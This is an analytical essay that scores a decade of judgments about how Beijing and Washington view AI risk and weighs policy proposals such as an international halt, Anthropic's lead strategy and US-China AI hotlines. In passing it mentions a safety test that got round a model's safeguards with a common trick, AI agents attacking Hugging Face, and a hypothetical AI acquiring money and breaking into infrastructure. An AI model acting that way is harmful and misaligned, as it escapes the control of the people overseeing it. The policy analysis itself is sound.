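The story about DeepSeek is one of many judgments about Beijing and Washington that people repeat without checking them against events. Analysts have described Chinese attitudes to AI's dangers since July 2017, when China's government published its national AI plan, so there is now a long record to check. Some analysts overlooked evidence that already existed, which suggests a fault in their method. Others were right at the time but their judgments became outdated, which shows only how quickly a government can change.

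A judgment has held if later events support its main claim, and partly held if they support only part of it. It is too vague to score if no likely event could have counted against it.

### Readings from 2018 to 2020

Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, judged in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that substantive discussions of AI ethics and safety were "emerging" in China. He listed the belief that people there hardly discussed these subjects as one of four common myths about Chinese AI. His best evidence was a November 2017 book by researchers from the technology company Tencent and a government think tank, which called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua's law school said people should embrace AI and not worry about it excessively, while the head of a legal institute wanted scholars to tackle the problems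 early.

Ding also gave figures that pointed the other way. Only one of the more than 150 people who attended a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute had funded 37 researchers to study AI safety, none of them in China. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. Ding concluded that China had little contact with Western institutions on AI safety. He credited these points to Brian Tse, who now argues that China takes the subject seriously.

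Both conclusions held up. In 2021, Gao Wen published a paper on the dangers of general AI and the science ministry issued ethical norms. Regular talks between Chinese and Western scientists began only in 2023. But "emerging" was a low-risk description, since almost any later discussion would have confirmed it.

According to Ding, the 2017 plan was the first in which the Chinese government outlined safety measures for AI. It called for China to have initial AI laws, ethical norms and the beginnings of an ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025, with a fuller system by 2030. The plan gave no details, and Ding did not predict whether Beijing would carry it out. Beijing largely met the 2025 goals. By that year regulators had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and were requiring companies to test chatbots before release. Those tests mostly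 look for forbidden content, so the plan's "control" did not mean stopping a runaway system.

Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security met officials, military researchers and executives on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. In the center's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reported that Chinese officials feared an AI arms race. Fu Ying, who later helped build China's AI safety association, had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about AI's threat to mankind. Allen also judged that most of the leadership thought greater military use of AI was inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. He didn't take this as proof that the officials' fears were insincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

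That judgment has held. Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 his army reportedly still wanted AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. But the officials in Allen's report mainly feared war between states. Allen told the technology site The Verge that one of them had described an unintended escalation involving a drone (Vincent 2019). His report is therefore weak evidence that Beijing already feared runaway AI in 2018.

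Allen added that Chinese AI researchers seemed to have "less grassroots concern" about the arms race than Western ones. He cited only Ding's count of three signatures and said the evidence was limited. Few signatures could mean little concern, but they could also mean that the organisers had few Chinese contacts, or that researchers thought it unwise to sign a foreign letter about weapons. Later surveys haven't settled whether Allen was right.

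Two other forecasts from these years are too vague to score because neither gave a date or a probability. Ding wrote that AI "may be" the first technology in which China succeeds in setting international standards. In a 2020 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania warned that the Chinese military "could" rush to deploy unsafe or untested weapons, though she was encouraged that its scientists had begun to debate safety.

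### Doubts about large models

The view that Chinese experts are mostly sceptical of large language models has long outlasted the evidence for it. In November 2025 Fu wrote that such scepticism was the "prevailing consensus" among them, and quoted some senior sceptics. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, thought the models were overhyped and still far from useful as production tools. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerated isolated successes.

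These quotations prove that sceptics exist, so the more modest part of Fu's claim has held. His claim of a consensus was already wrong when he made it. He relied on a survey published in 2023, but its respondents had answered in 2021 and mostly favoured developing strong AI. The government had also published its AI Plus plan three months before his article, and a leadership that doubted the technology altogether would not have done that.

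Some of his other examples are complaints about waste. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, objected in 2023 to companies building one foundation model after another when he wanted them to build applications on a few good ones. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Both men could have made these complaints while expecting a great deal from AI.

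In 2023, Bill Drexel judged that people in China voiced worries about advanced AI less often than people in the West. This more modest judgment has held up better, as it fits the later coded comparison of documents collected in April 2024.

### Rising concern

In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that China was treating AI safety as "an increasingly urgent concern". He cited warnings from leading scientists, a growing number of technical papers, and the party's call that July for oversight of AI safety. Three weeks later he told Colville there had been "a huge change in the last 18 months or so". He said the top leadership had stopped seeing AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion that it could leave to the internet regulator, and now saw it as a question of national power.

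Sheehan qualified this judgment. He said that the party's documents gave "a mixed picture", that it was unclear which risks they meant, and that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He would see further evidence if Beijing gave more power to existing laboratories that study frontier risks and regulators then required developers to test for those risks. A new body like the American and British safety institutes would be an even stronger signal.

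The results are mixed too. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared six months later, but in mid-2025 it had no separate staff or budget. By December 2026, regulators had still not required tests for catastrophic risks. But official writing about loss of control grew much more detailed in each of the next two years. Sheehan's main judgment, that concern was rising and regulation might follow, has held, though by his indicators Beijing had still required little.

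He made two other forecasts that summer and autumn. He told Colville that the text of a comprehensive AI law would most likely not appear for another two years, perhaps longer. Beijing's main measures since then have been narrower, such as guidelines and amendments, so this forecast has apparently held. He also thought any binding international agreement had little chance, and the two governments have not signed one.

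### The control cycle

Singer and Sheehan's theory that Beijing tightens control when it feels strong is harder to judge. Their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and few rules until early 2020, a "Crackdown Era" until late 2022, a "Catch-Up Era" after ChatGPT, and a "Crossroads Era" that began with DeepSeek's success. They warned that the weak economy made prediction harder, but they expected Beijing to feel freer to impose controls if growth recovered.

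Beijing did tighten control. Rules on labelling AI content took effect that September, and in 2026 officials restricted companion chatbots, issued guidelines for AI agents and proposed wide export controls on AI technology. But it is doubtful that Beijing felt strong at the time. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Anthropic's hacking model Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch their American rivals. Beijing had loosened its rules after ChatGPT caused a similar shock in 2022, but in 2026 it added more. Fear of foreign hackers and the wish to protect valuable technology explain the export controls at least as well as confidence does.

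This doesn't refute the theory, because the technologists' despair may not have reached Xi, but the theory leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Singer and Sheehan took faster approval of chatbots, with 238 generative AI services registered in 2024 against 64 the year before, as a sign that Beijing had grown confident in its control over content. Someone else could read the same figures as a loosening. If confidence can explain both stricter rules and quicker approvals, few events would count against the theory. It has partly held up, since it fits what happened up to 2025 but was a weak guide to what came next.

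### "Not AGI-pilled"

Many Western experts have said that China is not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some infer from this that its leaders don't fear it. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* contrasted China's interest in using AI for production with Washington's talk of a contest between superpowers. A year later, in the same *Los Angeles Times* article, Scott Kennedy of CSIS said that the Chinese saw "no single race, but multiple races", and were focusing on manufacturing and robots while America focused on AGI. The newspaper reported that most insiders agreed.

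They had good reasons. Beijing's main AI policy promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and Chinese companies have far less money for frontier research than American ones. Sheehan told the newspaper that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each.

The claim has held so far for the government's main strategy, but it was wrong from the start about DeepSeek and has since become wrong about other leading companies. By September 2026 Thompson found that the experts were becoming less certain. Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human help. Martin Chorzempa told him that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other laboratories discuss self-improvement on earnings calls. One exception to the government's position is a state-backed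 programme to develop AGI, which Fu mentions in passing, although the Chinese term often means only general-purpose AI. The programme's director, Song-Chun Zhu, thinks the excitement over large models has pushed aside more basic research.

The two countries may also mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect general intelligence to emerge slowly from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans imagine it arriving suddenly in software. A Chinese laboratory could be pursuing AGI without American observers recognising it.

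Even if a judgment about who is pursuing AGI is right, it doesn't show who fears it. In 2024, when Beijing's strategy was still mostly about applications, TC260 described AI seizing control from humans, and people can fear AI that only foreigners are building. DeepSeek, by contrast, wants AGI but has said little about the danger. Kyle Chan avoids this mistake in his September 2026 argument because he accepts that Chinese companies are working on AI self-improvement.

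### The missing doomers

In March 2026 *The New York Times* asked, in an article that The Star reprinted, where China's AI doomers were. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The reporters explained the gap by pointing to free and useful apps, official promotion, and decades in which new technology had accompanied rising living standards. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they trusted the government to keep out anything harmful. China also has no independent trade unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West.

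The account of Chinese public optimism about AI has held up. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a 2026 Stanford report in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but less than 45 per cent of Americans, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. The article also cautions that outsiders may mistake fear for optimism in a country where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

The headline, however, suggests that few people in China fear catastrophe, which was already misleading when it was published. The article quotes a business professor, a film director, a game developer and a technology writer, but none of the eminent scientists who had been warning about human extinction since at least 2023. It does report growing caution in the government, including a planned response to job losses, and ends with Xi's reported warning that AI must not "spiral out of control". Its polling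 figures show what the Chinese public thinks, but very little about the views of the elite.

### Two judgments about Washington

Judgments about Washington have become outdated faster. The belief that its concern under Biden would last has no obvious author, because it was more an assumption behind people's plans than a forecast. In 2024 governments were forming an international network of safety institutes, with the American one among its leading members. Sheehan's article of August 2024 measured China against the American and British institutes as models. The article appeared ten weeks before a presidential election, and Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's AI order if he won.

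The assumption proved wrong at the top of the federal government in January 2025, when he did so, and that June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. It held up better below that level, where the renamed centre kept testing models and California and New York passed laws that address the danger of AI evading its developers' control.

The opposite judgment, that the Trump administration would stay indifferent, then seemed correct for more than a year. On 11 May 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* quoted Aalok Mehta of CSIS as saying there was "right now" almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such talks would begin. Mehta may have been right about most policymakers, but his statement no longer matched the administration's policy.

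After Mythos changed its attitude, the administration ordered voluntary testing of new models and agreed with Beijing on an incident channel. The judgment that it was indifferent to AI's dangers in general has therefore not held up. It may still be indifferent to loss of control, since officials reacted mainly to a hacking tool and spoke mostly about hostile users. Bessent's November speech about keeping human judgment in command came closest to addressing loss of control.

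The administration's policy did reverse, but people who noticed the change overstated it, because the president still had no settled view. The *Los Angeles Times* called it a "surprise reversal" and wrote that the administration was reckoning for the first time with what AI could do if left unchecked. Jake Sullivan said that the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". Four months later Trump was attacking the people who warned about AI, and two months after that he said that super intelligence "may be too super".

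### Why analysts get it wrong

Many early errors came from treating a lack of translated sources as a lack of concern. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* repeated Ding's four myths and asked listeners how many they had heard. Most listeners could not have read the Chinese discussion, and even specialists missed parts of it. In *The Bostrom of China*, Ding translated a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and admitted that he had only recently heard of Zhao. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularized the subject.

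*What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019) gave another example, that of Zhou Zhihua, who leads an important laboratory at Nanjing University and had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it was possible. That was a more drastic position than most American scientists held at the time, and few of them would have known about it. Chinese officials were better informed about America. Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated and analysed American reports on AI, and one Chinese white paper summarised his earlier work.

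However, more translation would not have uncovered hidden alarm among Chinese officials. Sheehan told Colville that in about 2022 people in China sometimes discussed AI safety in private, but that it was absent from mainstream policy debate and barely present in mainstream science. Western readers who saw little concern then were partly right. Such judgments are safest when they state how much was examined. Ding did this in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* when asked whether Chinese laboratories used human feedback to train language models, a standard American method. He said he had seen no paper describing it, but that his study covered only 2020 to 2022 and he might have missed something.

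Analysts also generalise from one document or meeting to a whole leadership, as Fu did from a survey. After the party's decision of July 2024, some observers took a single clause as evidence that Beijing would build a formal safety body within the government, but Singer and Sheehan noted that months passed without clear signs of one. The Americans in Geneva could have made the opposite mistake if they assumed that the diplomats they met also spoke for TC260. Ding had warned in 2018 against seeing Chinese policy as monolithic, since ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments all pursue their own interests. Allen called any attempt to generalise about the leadership "inherently presumptuous". He then generalised several times himself, but he did tell readers what he had seen and whom he had met.

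A third error is to treat a government's current position as fixed. Chinese scientists became much more vocal within 18 months, and Washington's policy changed after one election and again after one AI model. Cultural explanations encourage the error because they can't account for such quick changes. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the science fiction American AI developers read when young had shaped how they imagine the technology's future. He may be right about the developers, but their reading doesn't explain why either country changed. Sheehan gave Thompson a better explanation of how the countries differ. He said Americans fit each new development into a story about AGI, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence without that story in mind. If so, the Chinese leaders' views depend on the evidence they have seen, and a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory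 could change those views quickly.

### How long such judgments last

| Judgment | Made | Verdict | How long it fitted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has little contact with Western safety research | March 2018 | Held | About 5 years |
| Chinese officials fear an arms race but pursue military AI | February 2019 | Held | Nearly 8 years so far |
| Concern under Biden will last | 2023–24 | Failed at the top | About 15 months |
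| Chinese concern is rising quickly | August 2024 | Held | Over 2 years so far |
| No text of a Chinese AI law for two years | September 2024 | Apparently held | The full 2 years |
| The Trump administration will stay indifferent | Early 2025 | Partly failed | About 15 months |
| China is not pursuing general AI | May 2025 | Partly held | Over 18 months for the state; never for DeepSeek |
| Beijing tightens control when it feels strong | July 2025 | Partly held | Unclear |
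| Chinese experts agree in doubting large models | November 2025 | Failed | Never |
| Washington has reversed itself | May 2026 | Partly held | About 4 months |

The three periods for Washington run from Biden's October 2023 order to its revocation, from Trump's inauguration to the announcement of Mythos, and from the *Los Angeles Times* article to Trump's remarks in September 2026.

Before 2023, a fair description of Chinese attitudes could stay accurate for years, because officials did not yet have much to react to from language models. Since then, judgments about the US government's views have stayed accurate for about 15 months, and for only a few months in 2026. Judgments about the direction of change in Beijing, or about slow matters such as legislation, have held up longer.

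Judging by this record, a description of either government's attitude probably stays accurate for about a year, and for less time after an election or a major incident. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten judgments, which were not randomly chosen, and several that still hold could fail next year. The end dates are also debatable. Another analyst might say that Washington's indifference ended with the testing order in June 2026 rather than with Mythos in April. But even a generous allowance for error would leave the two systematic comparisons of American and Chinese texts out of date, because their material is now more than two years old.

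## Policy proposals that depend on the answer

Many AI policies rest on a view of what Chinese or American leaders think, and would have to last much longer than such views usually stay accurate. Supporters of these policies could overestimate or underestimate how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, and they could also be wrong about American leaders.

### Proposals that need Beijing to be worried

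MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, which would need China's agreement. It presents its memo of Chinese statements as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". But wanting to coordinate is much weaker than being willing to stop, and only one of the twelve entries in the July 2026 edition records support for pausing any AI development. That entry is an open letter signed by Zeng Yi, who is a scientist, not a government official. Several others call for global rules or a United Nations body, but Beijing could have both without its companies slowing down.

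A halt would also leave the United States ahead, at least at first. To agree to one, Chinese leaders would have to fear losing control of AI enough to stop trying to catch up, or expect to fall further behind without a halt. None of the leaders' statements in the memo shows that fear or that expectation.

If MIRI is wrong about Beijing, the harm depends on when the mistake is discovered. If China refused an agreement at the start, campaigners would have wasted some time. If it signed and secretly continued development, American companies would have stopped while their rivals advanced. Rendall and colleagues therefore consider verification a key issue for any such agreement, along with whether governments would accept the monitoring required. They add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make a halt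 harder to police.

Good verification would reduce how much anyone has to believe about Beijing's fears. Suppose an agreement that China keeps is worth *B* to the United States, and one that China breaks costs *C*. Signing is worthwhile if the probability that China will keep it is greater than

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

In an invented example, Washington gains 50 from a halt if China complies and loses 50 if China cheats. Agreeing to the halt then makes sense only if Washington thinks China is more likely than not to comply. If inspectors could catch cheating early and cut the loss to 10, a 17 per cent chance of compliance would be enough. If a day of talks would lose Washington 1 and might lead to something worth 20, the talks need only a 5 per cent chance of success to break even. People who disagree about Chinese intentions can therefore still agree to hold talks.

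The Center for American Progress asked for little more than talks when it published its proposal before the September 2026 meetings. It wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. They would then ask outright whether China was open to ways of pacing AI development. If both sides were interested, they could work towards five results:

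- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a narrow definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The think tank argues that this requires self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that Chinese leaders have a reason to worry. Officials confident that they could shut down any dangerous system may not see the threat.

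The Center for American Progress's proposal would lose little of its value if American and Chinese leaders didn't take the risk seriously. It suggests that if either government refused to engage, other countries, companies and civil society should continue the discussions until conditions improved. The Center would also consider sharing some American safety methods even if China gave nothing in return, because Chinese companies might build them into the open models they release.

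By early December the two governments had agreed on an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, which partly deliver the first and third results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government has announced a shared definition of a security threat, a declaration on research or a presidential statement on loss of control. It is also not publicly known whether any American official asked the Chinese about pacing, so the opening may still be untested.

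A more general argument is that a shared fear of losing control can restrain both countries. Rendall and colleagues write that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, since the winner might be unable to control what it had built. But this interest can restrain leaders only if they recognise it, and Rendall and colleagues also predict that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

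Leaders who do recognise the danger may fear their rival more. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China took the lead suggests the warning is realistic.

Rendall and colleagues also see signs that neither country is racing as fast as it can. They find less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and point out that Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those signs are weak evidence that fear is slowing either country, because China may be short of chips or doubt that superintelligence is near, and the American government may want Nvidia to make money.

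### Proposals that assume Beijing will not stop

Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead depends on Chinese companies continuing at full speed. If Chinese companies also slowed down, American companies could slow down for as long as both sides wished.

Amodei designed his plan for a rival that would not stop, so it loses little if Beijing has little fear of losing control of AI. If Beijing is more worried than he thinks, the plan could do real damage. Tighter chip controls at the outset would confirm the Chinese suspicion that American safety talk is a trap, and could make China as uncooperative as the plan assumes.

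His company, Anthropic, had argued for a lead at greater length four months earlier. *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the American government closes loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. Democracies also adopt AI faster, and by 2028 they are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government does not act, and Chinese companies catch up or move ahead. Anthropic thinks the first future is achievable because China is so short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

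Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It accepts that more Chinese researchers and policy specialists now worry about AI risks, but it also argues that their concern has not brought Chinese safety practices up to American standards. It cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which the testers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model then complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is strong evidence about misuse, but it doesn't show which models are more likely to escape their makers' control.

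The second claim is that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. The reasoning is that the leading country has more influence over how others build AI. The Geneva talks count against the claim, since America was ahead in 2024 and the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls.

Anthropic also wants a lead because it expects the Chinese government to use powerful AI for repression, hacking and war. These arguments do not depend on how worried Beijing is about losing control of AI.

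American officials say that China will not pause, and they use this prediction as a reason for their own policy. The Center for American Progress suggests that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's mind, while on a pessimistic one he would refuse to pause anyway and is using China as an excuse. If the prediction is wrong, the two countries could miss an agreement that both would have accepted, because neither proposed it.

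The administration has already accepted some one-sided restraint in practice. It has held back some American models, and it exempted Chinese open models from its testing programme after American technology companies objected to restrictions on the Chinese models, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials would have had trouble justifying these decisions if they believed that the United States would lose the race by accepting any restraint China did not match.

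### Ding's criticism of Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks after Anthropic published its paper. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded and compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by 2028, so it thinks there is little time to secure a lead. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027, and says he has been hearing since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity, for example, took decades to change how armies operated, mostly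 through communications, transport and logistics.

Ding argues that if AI spreads slowly, a lead in 2028 matters less and the drawbacks of chip controls matter more. The controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips, which could make future controls useless.

He also doubts that an equally good Chinese model would give China an equal advantage, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. And he thinks Anthropic's two scenarios, an American victory and a world run by authoritarian AI, leave out other possible futures. The two countries' AI industries are less separate than the scenarios imply. For example, the American search company Perplexity lets its customers use a Chinese model.

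Ding's objection on safety bears most directly on the concern gap. He is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. He cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams compete to build powerful AI. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', adding teams increases the risk at low capability and reduces it at high capability. This is a reason not to treat Anthropic's claim as obvious, but the result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the leader's advantage. Ding makes a stronger practical point that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if the two countries wanted to use features built into chips to verify an agreement.

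The best reply to Ding's article is a comment beneath it by a reader who admired his book. The reader wrote that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility that AI would improve enormously in a short time by helping to build its successors. Ding mentions this possibility, but answers it with the example of three OpenAI engineers who used AI to write an entire software product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work. The example shows how hard it is for an organisation to adapt to AI, but an AI company could still use such systems to speed up its own research long before the rest of the economy adapted.

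The history of electricity is also a poor guide to loss of control, because an AI system can be dangerous before businesses or armies adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Ding's evidence therefore weakens Anthropic's argument about national power more than its argument about safety.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the British institute GovAI, questions the aim of extending the American lead over China before slowing down. Standard measures of ability consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She concludes that the problem is psychological and that a bigger lead in AI models will not reassure people who are anxious about losing, because they will always find something that China does better.

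She examines six supposed Chinese advantages, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Talent, electricity and data are inputs for building AI. The other three are commercial use, the popularity of open models, and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people mistake plans for achievements and resources for useful abilities.

Her evidence on the first three is persuasive. In the study she cites, 87 of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot replace missing chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same Western material. Qian asks whether each advantage could change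 who leads during a slowdown, and answers "Not much" for talent and electricity.

The best reply is that Anthropic has named a target lead of 12 to 24 months. That is roughly two to four times the six or seven months by which ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies trailed. It also fits the "extra year or two" that The Indian Express quotes Amodei as wanting for safety research.

If American companies lost a year to a slowdown, they would need to start 18 months ahead to still be six months ahead at the end, which is within Anthropic's range. If they lost two years, they would need to start 30 months ahead, which is outside it. They would need a smaller lead in both cases if, as ChinaTalk argues, a slowdown in America would slow China too.

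This reply shows that someone could set a sensible threshold, but nobody has promised to act on one. Anthropic presents a lead of 12 to 24 months as an advantage to secure, not as the point at which companies should slow down. Amodei calls for the largest possible lead and sets no limit. Qian's prediction will be hard to refute until a company or government commits to slowing down at a stated lead and then does so.

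Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities America has to lead in, for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining decisive power. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI in ordinary circumstances, but think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when a lead would be worth most.

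### Proposals meant to work either way

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The most important decisions would therefore be domestic, and any binding agreement between the two countries would be a bonus.

The purpose of talks would be to spread methods that make AI safer and to give each government some idea of what the other was doing, so that neither assumed the worst. Sheehan's main example is sharing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability, so he suggests a rule of thumb: if a method would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, America should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

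The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to trust the Soviet Union to benefit, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

Sheehan's approach requires less Chinese concern about losing control of AI than a treaty would, but it still requires some. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work. Such bargaining is more likely now that AI is on the same agenda as trade.

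If Beijing is more worried than it appears, working in parallel may achieve less than the two countries could have agreed on. The approach also does little to slow companies down, since the two governments could share tests and still press them to release models before anyone understood the results. Sheehan acknowledges that his plan may not be enough if the technology advances quickly.

A hotline needs even less agreement. Lucy Luo, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, first studied whether an American-Chinese AI hotline was feasible, then explained how to build one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*. She argues that it should fix the shortcomings of earlier crisis channels and meet the particular demands of frontier AI.

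The United States and China already have hotlines. They announced a secure link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. The Center for American Progress, which also wants an AI line, concedes that the existing ones have been used with mixed results. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* identifies gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience that a dedicated channel should fill. American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understood the technology.

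Lawfare describes two situations that show why. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell Beijing that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian AI from a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to respond.

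In the first situation, even an official who thought runaway superintelligence absurd would want to know whether a drone incident or a cyberattack was an accident. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they do not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Another Chinese expert, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, supports incident reporting and crisis communication if the arrangement is reciprocal and America does not set the terms alone.

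A hotline can still fail. Beijing might not answer, or might not believe what it heard, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the line to call it an accident. It may also be unclear who should answer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of talks with China. Responsibility is also divided in China. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, which would at least settle who should be told in the worst cases.

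### If American concern changes

Nearly all of these proposals depend on Washington as well as on China's sincerity, though most discussion is about China's sincerity. A lead makes AI safer only if American companies use it to slow down, and nothing in Anthropic's first scenario would force them to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier proposed that America gain a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals.

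American concern could also rise. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed binding federal safety standards, independent audits, and a hotline to Beijing. The standards would cover systems that operate beyond human control, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). They would require companies to report serious failures to the government, which would help the hotline work. Chinese officials have also asked for evidence that American rules bind American companies, and the standards would provide it.

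The ratings in this table are judgments about how much of its value each proposal would lose. The last column assumes that American concern falls. A rise in concern would help every proposal except the official refusal to pause.

| Proposal | If Chinese concern is overstated | If Chinese concern is understated | If American concern falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt (MIRI) | Nearly everything: Beijing refuses or cheats | Nothing | Nearly everything: Washington refuses |
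| Testing the opening (Center for American Progress) | Little: some time and effort | Little: it could have asked for more | Much: nobody raises pacing |
| Restraint through shared fear (Rendall and colleagues) | Much, though safety research still helps | Nothing | Much: fear of China prevails |
| Pacing within the largest possible lead (Amodei) | Little | Much: chip controls alienate a possible partner | Much: companies spend the lead on speed |
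| A lead of 12 to 24 months (Anthropic) | Little | Some: the case about repression and war remains | Much of its safety value |
| Refusing to pause because China won't (official American line) | Nothing | Much: both miss a possible agreement | Nothing |
| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Some: talks end, but American safety work continues | Some: it settles for too little | Much: the American half stalls |
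| AI hotline (Luo) | Little | Little | Some: companies report fewer incidents |
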